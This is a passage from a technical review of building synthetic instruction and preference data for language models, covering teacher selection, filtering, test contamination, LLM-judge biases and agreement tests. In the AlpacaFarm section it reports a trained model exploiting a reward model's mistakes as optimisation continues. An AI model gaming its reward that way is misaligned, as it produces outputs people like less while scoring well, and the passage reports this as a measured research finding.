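The later datasets also had better questions, and the last had a different teacher, so size does not explain all of the improvement. Copying a teacher can clearly improve problem solving. On AIME 2025, which the team did not use while designing the dataset, the final student scored 53.3, compared with 8.0 for the model it started from.

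The Berkeley argument about factual knowledge held up better. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the final student scored 10.2, below its starting model's 12.7. This is weak evidence because the exam is too hard for any model of this size, but it gives no sign that the student acquired expert knowledge from the traces.

Several things had changed since 2023. SFT trains the student on every token of the response, so a trace breaks a difficult problem into thousands of small steps, most of which the student can almost make already. Training on a trace that checks a calculation can teach a habit that works on new problems, whereas training on a recalled date does not help the student recall other dates. The dataset was also far larger. Its 1.2 million traces contain billions of tokens if they average only a few thousand each, compared with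 at most 150 million in the Berkeley experiments. The questions closely matched the skills being tested, the condition under which Gudibande and colleagues had also found imitation effective. The student was also much better before this training, scoring 70.8 on MATH500, a set of competition problems. No experiment separates these causes, though the form of the response and the strength of the student probably account for a lot.

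### Choosing a teacher

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the models with the best benchmark scores make the best teachers. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on each set of responses. They scored each student by averaging its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

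Within several model families, a larger model was a worse teacher than a smaller one. Gemma-2-9B beat Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B beat the 405-billion-parameter version. Smaller teachers were not better in general, however, since Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best. On a second set of instructions, GPT-4 came last of seven teachers. Its student averaged 5.7, compared with 16.2 for Qwen2.5-72B's student. The researchers suspect that the LLM judges gave low scores to the short responses learned from GPT-4. But the length-corrected scores show the same gap, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Every score in the study comes from an LLM judge, so some of these differences may reflect the judge's bias.

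Xu and colleagues argue that a teacher also has to be compatible with its student, and they combine quality and compatibility in one score:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's responses, and $L$ is the student's average loss on those responses before training. The loss is high when the student assigns the responses low probability. The constant $\beta$, set to 3 in the paper, controls how much the loss lowers the teacher's score. For example, a teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0 scores 2.50, lower than a teacher with a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8, which scores 2.65.

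This formula's rankings had an average correlation of 0.89 with the students' actual rankings. The same reward model without the compatibility term achieved 0.87, so the term added very little. The choice of reward model mattered more, since another, ArmoRM, achieved only 0.57. These results support scoring a sample of each candidate's responses with a good reward model, but they are much weaker evidence that compatibility explains the ranking.

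Guha and colleagues found a similar reversal with reasoning traces. DeepSeek R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But students trained on 31,600 examples did better with QwQ as the teacher, by an average of 1.9 points when the questions were about code and 2.6 when they were about mathematics. It may have helped that the student was also a Qwen model, since Xu and colleagues had found that students tend to learn better from teachers in their own model family. Students of the third candidate, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 13 to 15 points lower than QwQ's, so avoiding Phi mattered far more than choosing correctly between R1 and QwQ.

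More training can also make a model a better teacher. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, compared two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one after instruction tuning only and one after DPO and reinforcement learning as well. Both answered the same 250,333 instructions. Switching to the more fully trained teacher raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on WildBench, a test built from real conversations, from 32.6 to 48.0, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 39.8 to 55.2.

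The two teachers have the same size, architecture and pretraining, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. It does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from DPO. An LLM judge also scored the students, and preference training may have given the teacher a style that such judges rate highly.

The main proposal of Ichinose and colleagues follows from the Berkeley argument. If the teacher's factual knowledge does not transfer, they reason, then the parts of a response that express it are noise to the student. Their method therefore compares the teacher with its own base model at every token and favours the tokens that instruction tuning and later training made more likely. The score of a candidate token $v$ is:

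$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{post}}(v) - \log P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

Suppose the finished teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.40 and "The" 0.50, while its base model gives them 0.05 and 0.45. "Sure" scores 2.08 and "The" scores 0.11, so the method picks "Sure", even though the teacher alone would pick "The" more often. A cutoff excludes tokens to which the teacher gives a very low probability.

Across nine teacher-student pairs, the method raised the average WildBench score from 45.3 to 48.9. When the researchers rescored seven of the pairs on 300 questions with GPT-5.5 as the judge, the gains were smaller, from zero to about two points. To use the method, a team needs the weights of both the finished teacher and its base model, which rules out closed models and some open-weight ones.

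### When the teacher is too strong

In 2026, a stronger teacher still did not always produce a better student. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the best of three teachers produced the weakest student. One common explanation is a capacity gap. According to *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a strong teacher may reason in ways that a small student cannot reproduce. The paper favours starting with weaker teachers and moving to stronger ones as the student improves.

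This can happen when the teacher skips steps. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter teachers with almost identical accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%. The second had additional training that penalised long responses. The first teacher's student reached 58.96%, and the second's reached 56.88%. A model that has mastered a type of problem can omit steps that a smaller one still needs to write down. The experiment used a form of reinforcement learning that transfers the teacher's preferences about individual tokens, so the effect may be larger or smaller in SFT. Popular teachers differ in how much detail they give. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as concise and DeepSeek R1's as generally more detailed.

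A correct response can therefore still be a poor example for a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing this directly by showing the student part of a correct solution, having it write the rest several times, and counting how often it succeeds. If a student fails even when given most of the solution, the solution is probably written in steps the student cannot follow.

In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, finds the step where the student's own solution went wrong and writes several corrections. The method then keeps correct solutions whose first new steps the student is most likely to reproduce. Of the methods compared, it gave both student models the highest average accuracy across GSM8K, MATH and three other tests.

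The teacher itself can also be changed. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) adapts it to the student before it writes any data, using reinforcement learning because ordinary distillation towards the student destroyed the teacher's ability to reason.

Other evidence suggests that teams should not worry too much about the capacity gap. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that the benefits of a stronger teacher could outweigh the gap in experiments with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. Much of the benefit came from more training data, presumably because a stronger teacher solves more of the problems. The paper recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all, then choosing the stronger teacher if the candidates differ substantially.

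A pilot can help choose between teacher models that seem similarly good. *AgentMath* (2025) had two candidates, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, write solutions for 20,000 training examples, then trained the same student model on each set. The student scored 60.5% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025 when trained on DeepSeek-V3's solutions, and 59.3% and 51.7% when trained on Qwen3-235B's, so *AgentMath* used DeepSeek-V3. However, each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so both differences amount to less than half a problem. With a result that close, price or licence terms would be a better reason to choose.

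### Format checks, duplicates and test questions

Even a good teacher produces some bad responses, and teams usually start with the cheapest filters. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that NVIDIA uses to build datasets. Validators check the structure of each record, and LLM judges score its content. The software keeps rejected records with the checks they failed, so a team can see whether a faulty rule is rejecting good data. Users also generate and inspect a small sample before starting a full run.

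Format checks look for empty fields, broken code blocks and responses that stop mid-sentence. Peng and colleagues, for example, limited GPT-4's responses to 512 tokens, which would have cut off any longer response. *OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires each question and answer to pass simple checks for format, triviality and safety before assessing its value for training.

Guha and colleagues tested three levels of deduplication (none, removing exact copies, and removing near-copies as well), each with one, four or sixteen responses per question. For science questions, the nine combinations had average scores between 34.2 and 36.2, with no clear pattern. They finally chose to remove exact duplicates in mathematics and science, and not to deduplicate the code questions. At least for reasoning data, repeating a question seems to do little harm if the responses differ.

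Removing questions that also appear in the tests matters more, because the results can't be trusted otherwise. Ichinose and colleagues found that 32.5% of the prompts in MT-Bench and 23.7% of those in AlpacaEval 2 appear word for word in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Including near matches, the figures were 51% and 39%. WildBench had little overlap, at 2%. The overlap with MT-Bench casts some doubt on Ma and colleagues' comparison with Magpie, because that comparison relied on MT-Bench and took its human instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

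Ichinose and colleagues then removed all examples close to a test prompt and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 80,000 examples from each dataset. The model trained on Ma and colleagues' human instructions with Gemma responses scored 33.8 on WildBench, against 26.5 for the model trained on Magpie. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 37.5%, against 25.2%, although the Magpie model was slightly ahead without the correction. The advantage of real requests therefore mostly remained after the near-matches were removed, and it also appeared on benchmarks other than MT-Bench.

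Checking training data for text that overlaps with test questions cannot catch every leak. Fan and colleagues screened their data this way, but in the medical half of their study they used the official test questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, to guide data generation. The MedQA score they report is therefore not a fair test of the method, even if no exam question appears in the training set.

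### Several responses, and the best one kept

Another option is to generate several responses to each instruction and keep the best, as Meta did for Llama 3. The measured benefit over using ordinary samples is small, and smaller than the harm from using the worst responses. Xu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write five responses to each instruction and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 13.9 when trained on the best responses, 13.8 on ordinary samples and 12.0 on the worst. A second student scored 17.4, 16.8 and 15.1.

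Their choice of reward model may partly explain the small gain. They used ArmoRM, which was the poorest of their three reward models at ranking teachers, and a better model might find better responses.

Ichinose and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to choose among five responses, and the average WildBench score rose from 45.3 to 46.7. On MT-Bench, seven of the nine students scored slightly lower than without selection, mostly by less than the margin of error. By their measure, generating and judging five responses took about ten times as much compute as generating one.

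For reasoning data, keeping all the sampled responses may be better than filtering them. Guha and colleagues trained on 16 responses to each question, which let them enlarge a dataset without finding new questions. In their science experiments, 16 responses per question worked about as well as four and slightly better than one.

A team can also discard every example in the dataset that scores below a single reward-model threshold. This is riskier than comparing responses to a single instruction, because scores for different tasks may not be comparable. A reward model that gives higher scores to long, friendly explanations will rate a correct one-word answer poorly, so a single threshold could remove most of the tasks that need one-word answers. It is safer to set a separate threshold for each type of task and read a sample of the rejected examples.

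### Checking the answer

Mathematics and code allow a more objective filter. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run generated code on unit tests, which supply inputs and check the outputs. The first OpenThoughts dataset, with 114,000 examples, used both checks and discarded every trace with a wrong answer. These checks don't examine the reasoning, so a trace with a mistake in its reasoning still passes if the final answer is right.

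Filters also change which problems remain. The pipeline in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* drops problems the teacher cannot solve, because it has no correct solution to use. Any filter that requires a correct answer does the same. The hardest problems are the most likely to be dropped, and they are where the student has the most to learn. Sampling more responses to those problems, or sending them to a stronger teacher, recovers some of them.

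### From AlpaGasus to keeping everything

The most influential argument for heavy filtering in 2023 was *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues). Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response in Alpaca's dataset from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA on those examples with Alpaca's settings. The smaller dataset cut the training time for the 7-billion-parameter model from 80 minutes to 14.

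With GPT-4 as the judge, AlpaGasus, the model trained on the filtered data, beat Alpaca on all four sets of test instructions. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples, so the improvement came from the selection, not the smaller size. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 instructions and, by majority vote, preferred AlpaGasus on 63 and Alpaca on 33, with 64 ties.

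The benchmark results were less impressive. AlpaGasus beat Alpaca by about a point at most on three benchmarks, but it scored lower on MMLU, with 46.1 against 47.9 for the larger models and 38.8 against 40.9 for the smaller ones. When Chen and colleagues trained on 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 of the selected examples, the largest set gave the best results every time, so they did not show that less data is better in itself.

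AlpaGasus worked because Alpaca's data contained many bad responses. But filtering out a bad response also throws away its instruction. Peng and colleagues kept all 52,000 instructions by having a better model answer them. Strong teacher models are now cheap to run, so regenerating an old dataset's responses is usually better than filtering them.

In 2025, Guha and colleagues tested whether filtering still helps when the teacher is strong. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 responses with DeepSeek R1, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of the responses that passed. The scores below are averages over eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

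| Responses kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 |
| A random half | 41.6 |
| The shortest | 41.1 |
| Those that a GPT model verified | 40.0 |
| Those without long paragraphs | 38.0 |

None of the filters in the table beat keeping a random half of the data. In code and science some did, but none improved on keeping everything, so the team did not filter answers in the final dataset. One likely reason is that a long trace with a wrong final answer still contains many sound steps. The verifier in the table was a language model, which makes mistakes, so the result is weaker evidence against filtering with unit tests or known solutions.

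Choosing the questions was more effective than choosing the responses. For code, Guha and colleagues kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, and for mathematics and science, those that drew the longest responses. In mathematics and code, the best of these filters raised average scores by about four to six points compared with choosing questions at random. Using only the two best sources of code questions gave an average score of 41.3, against 36.4 for a mixture of 16 sources.

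Fan and colleagues question whether anyone can recognise good training data by reading it. They estimate how much each example would help by comparing the change it would make to the student with the change that would improve the student's answers on a validation set. By this measure, some synthetic examples were much less useful than real ones with very similar meanings. They then trained a model to write instructions for the teacher that lead to more useful examples. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 57.0 on the history questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when trained on the resulting data, and 52.8 when trained on WildChat, the best of the existing datasets. The validation questions came from the same history section, so the gain shows what tuning data towards a known target can achieve. The lead over the best existing dataset was only 1.5 points on SuperGPQA's history questions, which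 were not used in the tuning.

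## Using a model to compare and label responses

For most open-ended requests, no program can check which of two responses is better, so many teams use an LLM judge to label the pair. The verdict from a single call can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which response comes first in the prompt. Careful teams therefore query the judge more than once and discard some of the verdicts.

### From two responses to one label

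The judge's prompt contains the instruction, both responses and a guide to what counts as better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving judges the same guideline that human annotators used, with small cuts, and up to eight labelled pairs as examples. The judge writes a short justification and then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The usual procedure is:

1. Put the two responses in random order and record which came first.
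2. Ask the judge whether response 1 or response 2 is better, and translate the answer back to the original response.
3. Repeat with the order reversed, and sometimes with other judges or other wordings of the prompt.
4. Take the label with the most votes.
5. Remove the pair if the votes are tied or the judge calls the responses equal.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, gave their crowd workers a practice example that shows why step 3 matters. The instruction is to change the first verb of "I love surfing" to a synonym. One response is "I hate surfing" and the other is "I don't like surfing", so both are wrong and they are nearly the same. Suppose a judge leans slightly towards whatever it reads first:

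| Call | Response 1 | Response 2 | Verdict | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "I hate surfing" | "I don't like surfing" | Response 1 | "I hate surfing" |
| Second | "I don't like surfing" | "I hate surfing" | Response 1 | "I don't like surfing" |

The votes cancel out and the program removes the pair. With only the first call, the dataset would have gained a label that depended on the order of the responses. In another practice example, the task is to paraphrase a question about the capital of France. One response answers "Paris" and the other rephrases the question. A competent judge picks the rephrasing in either position, so its verdict changes from 2 to 1 when the responses are swapped, but both votes go to the same response.

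Randomizing the order of the responses and judging each pair only once stops position bias from consistently favoring either side across the dataset, but verdicts that depend on order become random labels. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports this for four judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one response is objectively correct. Where swapping the responses changed the verdict, the judges' first verdicts were right on 47–51% of pairs, which is about chance. They were right on 60–69% of the other pairs, so verdicts that stay the same after a swap are still often wrong.

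### AlpacaFarm and the case for noisy labels

To study preference training without paying for human labels in every experiment, Dubois and colleagues at Stanford built a simulator that used OpenAI's models in place of human annotators, and checked it against real annotators. A LLaMA 7B model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 of Alpaca's instructions, and both people and models labelled the pairs.

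The human annotators were 16 Mechanical Turk workers who had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a qualification test. The simulated pool had 13 annotators, of which five used GPT-4, four ChatGPT and four text-davinci-003. They differed in their prompts, worked examples and the number of pairs they judged at once. Two of the GPT-4 annotators had instructions to prefer long or short responses.

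The simulated pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the team dropped a worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That worker may have been careless, but dropping people who disagree with GPT-4 tends to raise the measured agreement. The simulated labels were 45 times cheaper than crowd workers' labels according to the paper's introduction, and 50 times cheaper according to its abstract.

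The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people at least as well as the pool did, but it was a poor simulator. A reward model only approximates what annotators prefer. As training raises the reward score, people's preference for the student's responses first rises and then falls, because the student begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Dubois and colleagues saw this over-optimisation when they used human labels, but with GPT-4's labels the win rate kept rising. With GPT-4's labels, choosing the best of 1,024 responses also scored much higher than PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas human annotators rated PPO higher.

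The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. They measured how often a single label departs from the majority, which was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt and 0.26 for the varied pool of annotators. When they flipped 25% of the pool's labels at random, the figure rose to 0.43 and over-optimisation appeared. The random flips contributed more to the over-optimisation than the variety of annotators did. To flip 25% of the labels, the program replaced half of them with random labels, half of which matched the original anyway, so the team needed to buy only half as many.

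This is good evidence that label noise contributes to over-optimisation, but the match with human data is partly by design, because the team tested several rates of label flipping and chose the lowest one that produced the effect. GPT-4 also evaluated the students trained on its own labels, so the rising curve does not show that people would have kept preferring them. The simulator's ranking of training methods is more impressive. It had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human labels and human evaluation, or 0.94 without the ready-made models that the team had not trained.

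Noisy labels are useful for simulating annotators but harmful for training a finished model. Human judges gave a student trained with PPO on the clean GPT-4 labels a 50% win rate against text-davinci-003, compared with 43% for one trained on the noisy labels.

### UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4's judgements directly as training data on a much larger scale. They collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets, including Evol-Instruct and ShareGPT. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, and generated 255,864 responses in total.

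The pool includes strong and weak models from the same families because, if all the good responses came from one family, a reward model could learn to recognise that family's style instead of quality. Each response was also written under a randomly chosen principle, such as a reminder to be honest, to make the responses more varied.

GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Instruction-following:** whether the response does what the request requires.
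- **Truthfulness:** whether it fits the facts and avoids contradicting itself.
- **Honesty:** whether it expresses uncertainty where it should.
- **Helpfulness:** whether it is useful and informative.

The prompt described what each score meant and showed all four responses together, so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for each score. In a separate call for each response, it wrote a critique suggesting improvements. The scores and critiques total more than a million pieces of feedback.

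Each response's overall score is the average of its four scores, and comparing the overall scores gives preference pairs. The four responses to each instruction make six pairs, so the dataset could have had about 384,000. It has 340,025, presumably because responses with equal scores give no preference. The largest human-labelled dataset in the paper's comparison had 118,263.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether scoring four dimensions separately worked better than giving one overall score. Their reward model, trained on UltraFeedback and several human-labelled datasets, predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 71.0% using the four scores and 69.9% using the overall score. However, GPT-4 gave the overall scores to one response at a time and the four scores with the responses side by side, which could explain the small difference.

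This became a standard method for open models. The Tülu 3 team, for example, had GPT-4o score responses from a pool of models on the same four dimensions.

### Position, length and formatting

Apart from favouring related models, the best-documented errors of LLM judges concern the order, length and formatting of responses. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. They showed each pair from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. When the order was swapped, a typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so judges that reason first may behave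 differently.

Asking a model to repeat the same comparison does not remove position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased of the 21 models, yet its reliability was 0.992 out of 1 when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons. Collecting several votes with the responses in the same order would therefore mostly repeat the same mistake.

A team also cannot assume which position a judge will favour. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 329 verdicts on pairs of summaries depended on order, and 83% of those favoured the second summary. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality.

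Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the effect of the usual corrections. Judging each pair in both orders and calling contradictory verdicts a tie raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, the same correction lowered GPT-4o's score from 73.4% to 62.3%. Every tie there counted as an error, but a team labelling training data would discard the tied pairs, so it would lose some data without adding wrong labels.

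A better prompt reduces the number of ties. When Soumik combined swapping with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 called 12.5% of pairs ties, compared with 32.8% for swapping alone. Its agreement with people rose from 58.0% with the basic prompt to 69.5% with the combined method.

A model judge's preference for longer responses is harder to assess because people often prefer them too. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated annotators chose it 64% of the time, so only the difference of two percentage points is clearly the model's error.

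Recent measurements of length bias seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won only 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. But Soumik had judges compare responses with versions nearly three times as long that added detail without new facts. Llama 3.3 70B picked the longer version more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the shorter version more often, by 12 points.

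Norman and Soumik both tested Llama 3.3 70B, so their results probably differ because of the response pairs they used. Ordinary responses differ in many ways, which can hide an effect that appears when only length changes. The effect also depends on the kind of text added. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that judges penalised obvious padding, but several rewarded sentences that sounded authoritative and had no content.

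That paper also tests a statistical correction that estimates how much each judge favours elaboration and adjusts the rankings for it. The correction helped with strongly biased judges, made little difference for nearly neutral ones, and made results slightly worse for one that preferred brevity. Soumik found no prompting method that reduced length bias across all the models. A team should therefore measure its own judge's bias before correcting it.

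Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. When the content was the same, four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings, lists and bold type to plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. Asking the judges to reason first reduced the preference but did not remove it. A simple solution is to strip the formatting from both responses before judging, unless the instruction asks for a particular format.

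### Pairs on which people disagree

A well-calibrated judge would be less certain about pairs that people disagree about, and some studies suggest that models behave this way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with people, and with each other, mostly on texts that people also disagree about. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "hard to say" more often on questions where the three human annotators disagreed.

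*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the spread of five people's politeness ratings on 498 requests, and found no model whose confidence tracked that spread. A judge's stated confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how contested a label is. Disagreement between several judges is probably a better warning, and letting each judge answer that it cannot decide is also useful.

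Agreement between repeated votes also gives some indication of whether a label is right. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, compared labels from three LLM votes with human judgements. Where people reached a consensus, unanimous labels matched it 77.4% of the time and 2–1 labels 57.9%. These figures are rough because each group started with only 50 pairs, but they support removing split votes. They also show that unanimous labels can still be wrong fairly often.

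### Testing a judge with Cohen's kappa

Before relying on a model judge, a team can have people label a random sample from the same task and compare their labels with the judge's. The judge's results on another task are a poor substitute. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and next to last on JudgeBench.

The simplest measure is the percentage of labels that match, but some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

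$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two annotators chose independently, each keeping their own overall proportions of labels. Suppose a person and a judge label the same 200 pairs:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers A | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Person prefers B | 20 | 60 | 80 |
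| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The person and the judge agree on 150 of the 200 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.75. The person chooses A 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 55% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.60 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.51$. Kappa is $(0.75 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51)$, or 0.49. The correction for chance matters more when one label is much more common. If each annotator chose A 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.82, and 85% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

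Published agreement percentages and kappas are not always comparable, because they do not always cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report 84.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if chance agreement is one third, as they estimate, 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentage excludes and the kappa apparently includes.

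No single kappa is high enough for every task, so it is natural to compare a model judge's kappa with the kappa between two people. Even when the two are similar, the judge can make different mistakes from people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted chatbot replies by what happened to a claim after the user challenged it. Its kappa with an expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people, but on the replies where both people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%, so the judge mostly failed at the finer distinctions.

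### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison between a model judge and people into a yes-or-no decision. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the others.

For each left-out person, $\rho_f$ is the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_h$ is the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that:

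$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

The judge is cheaper than human annotators, so the margin $\varepsilon$ allows it to be slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than one annotator on 15, worse on 22, and ties on 63. Then $\rho_f$ is 0.78 and $\rho_h$ is 0.85, a gap of 0.07. With a margin of 0.2, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the judge wins before the correction for multiple tests. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.3. The judge does not win, even though the gap is smaller than the margin, because the sample is too small to rule out a gap of 0.1 or more.

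Calderon and colleagues tested six models on MT-Bench comparisons, the task closest to labelling preference pairs, and none passed. GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of items, which was not enough to pass. The test had limited power because the dataset had only three experts, who labelled about 82 items each on average. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

The test needs the same people to label all the items, but preference datasets often collect a few labels each from many people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how agreement within the panel changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. By default, the judge passes if disagreement very probably rises by no more than 10%. For example, if the human panel has a chance-corrected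 agreement of 0.40, its disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by up to 0.06.

The newer test covered 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with one standard prompt, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues chose the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Results varied widely by task. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

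Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. On such data, a pass may mean only that the judge's labels are no worse than very noisy human ones. The test also replaces only one label in three, so a pass is weaker evidence for removing people altogether.

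### Sending the right pairs to people

A team can have a model label most pairs and have people label the ones where human labels would help most. This approach, called routing, resembles the 2021 experiments in which people relabelled the examples GPT-3 was least confident about.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a way to find likely mistakes after a language model has labelled every pair of responses. The team trains a reward model on those labels and uses its scores to identify groups of pairs that the language model probably got wrong. People relabel pairs from these groups, and the process repeats with the corrected data. The aim is to match the quality of full human labelling with much less human work.

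In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues built a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and LLM labels. They used it to choose which pairs humans should label, looking for the mix with the best predicted performance. Human labels were most useful for requests with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex aims. A plausible explanation is that LLMs handle the simplest requests well enough, while people also struggle with the most complex ones.

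Newer work tries to make routing cheaper and to make more use of each human label. *Will the Judge Flip?* predicts from a judge model's internal activations whether swapping the order of the responses would change its verdict, which could identify unreliable labels without a second call to the judge. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), on labelling for online shops, combines two decisions: whether the model should reason before answering and whether a person should take over. It also uses the human answers to improve the prompt and the labelling rules.

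If a team sends annotators only the pairs that the judge is uncertain about, many of those pairs will have no clear answer, because judges tend to disagree on the same items that divide people. One more opinion on such a pair will add little. Human labels should help most where people agree with each other and the judge is wrong. Some of those pairs will have confident, unanimous verdicts from the judges, so the team should also send annotators a random sample of the pairs it would otherwise leave to the model.

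## Whose outputs a team may train on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. The bans cover everything a teacher model writes, because instructions, responses and judgments are all outputs. Open-weight models usually have more permissive terms, which is one reason open datasets now rely on them.

### Terms for closed models

The three companies word the ban differently. In the 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI prohibits customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. It makes two exceptions, one for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided customers do not distribute or sell them, and one for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its service.

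Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, prohibit customers from accessing Claude to build a competing product, train a competing AI model, or help anyone else try to do either. The clause makes an exception for uses Anthropic expressly approves, but its wording leaves unclear whether the exception can cover training or only reselling the service. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibits using the service to develop competing models, and the clause contains no exceptions.

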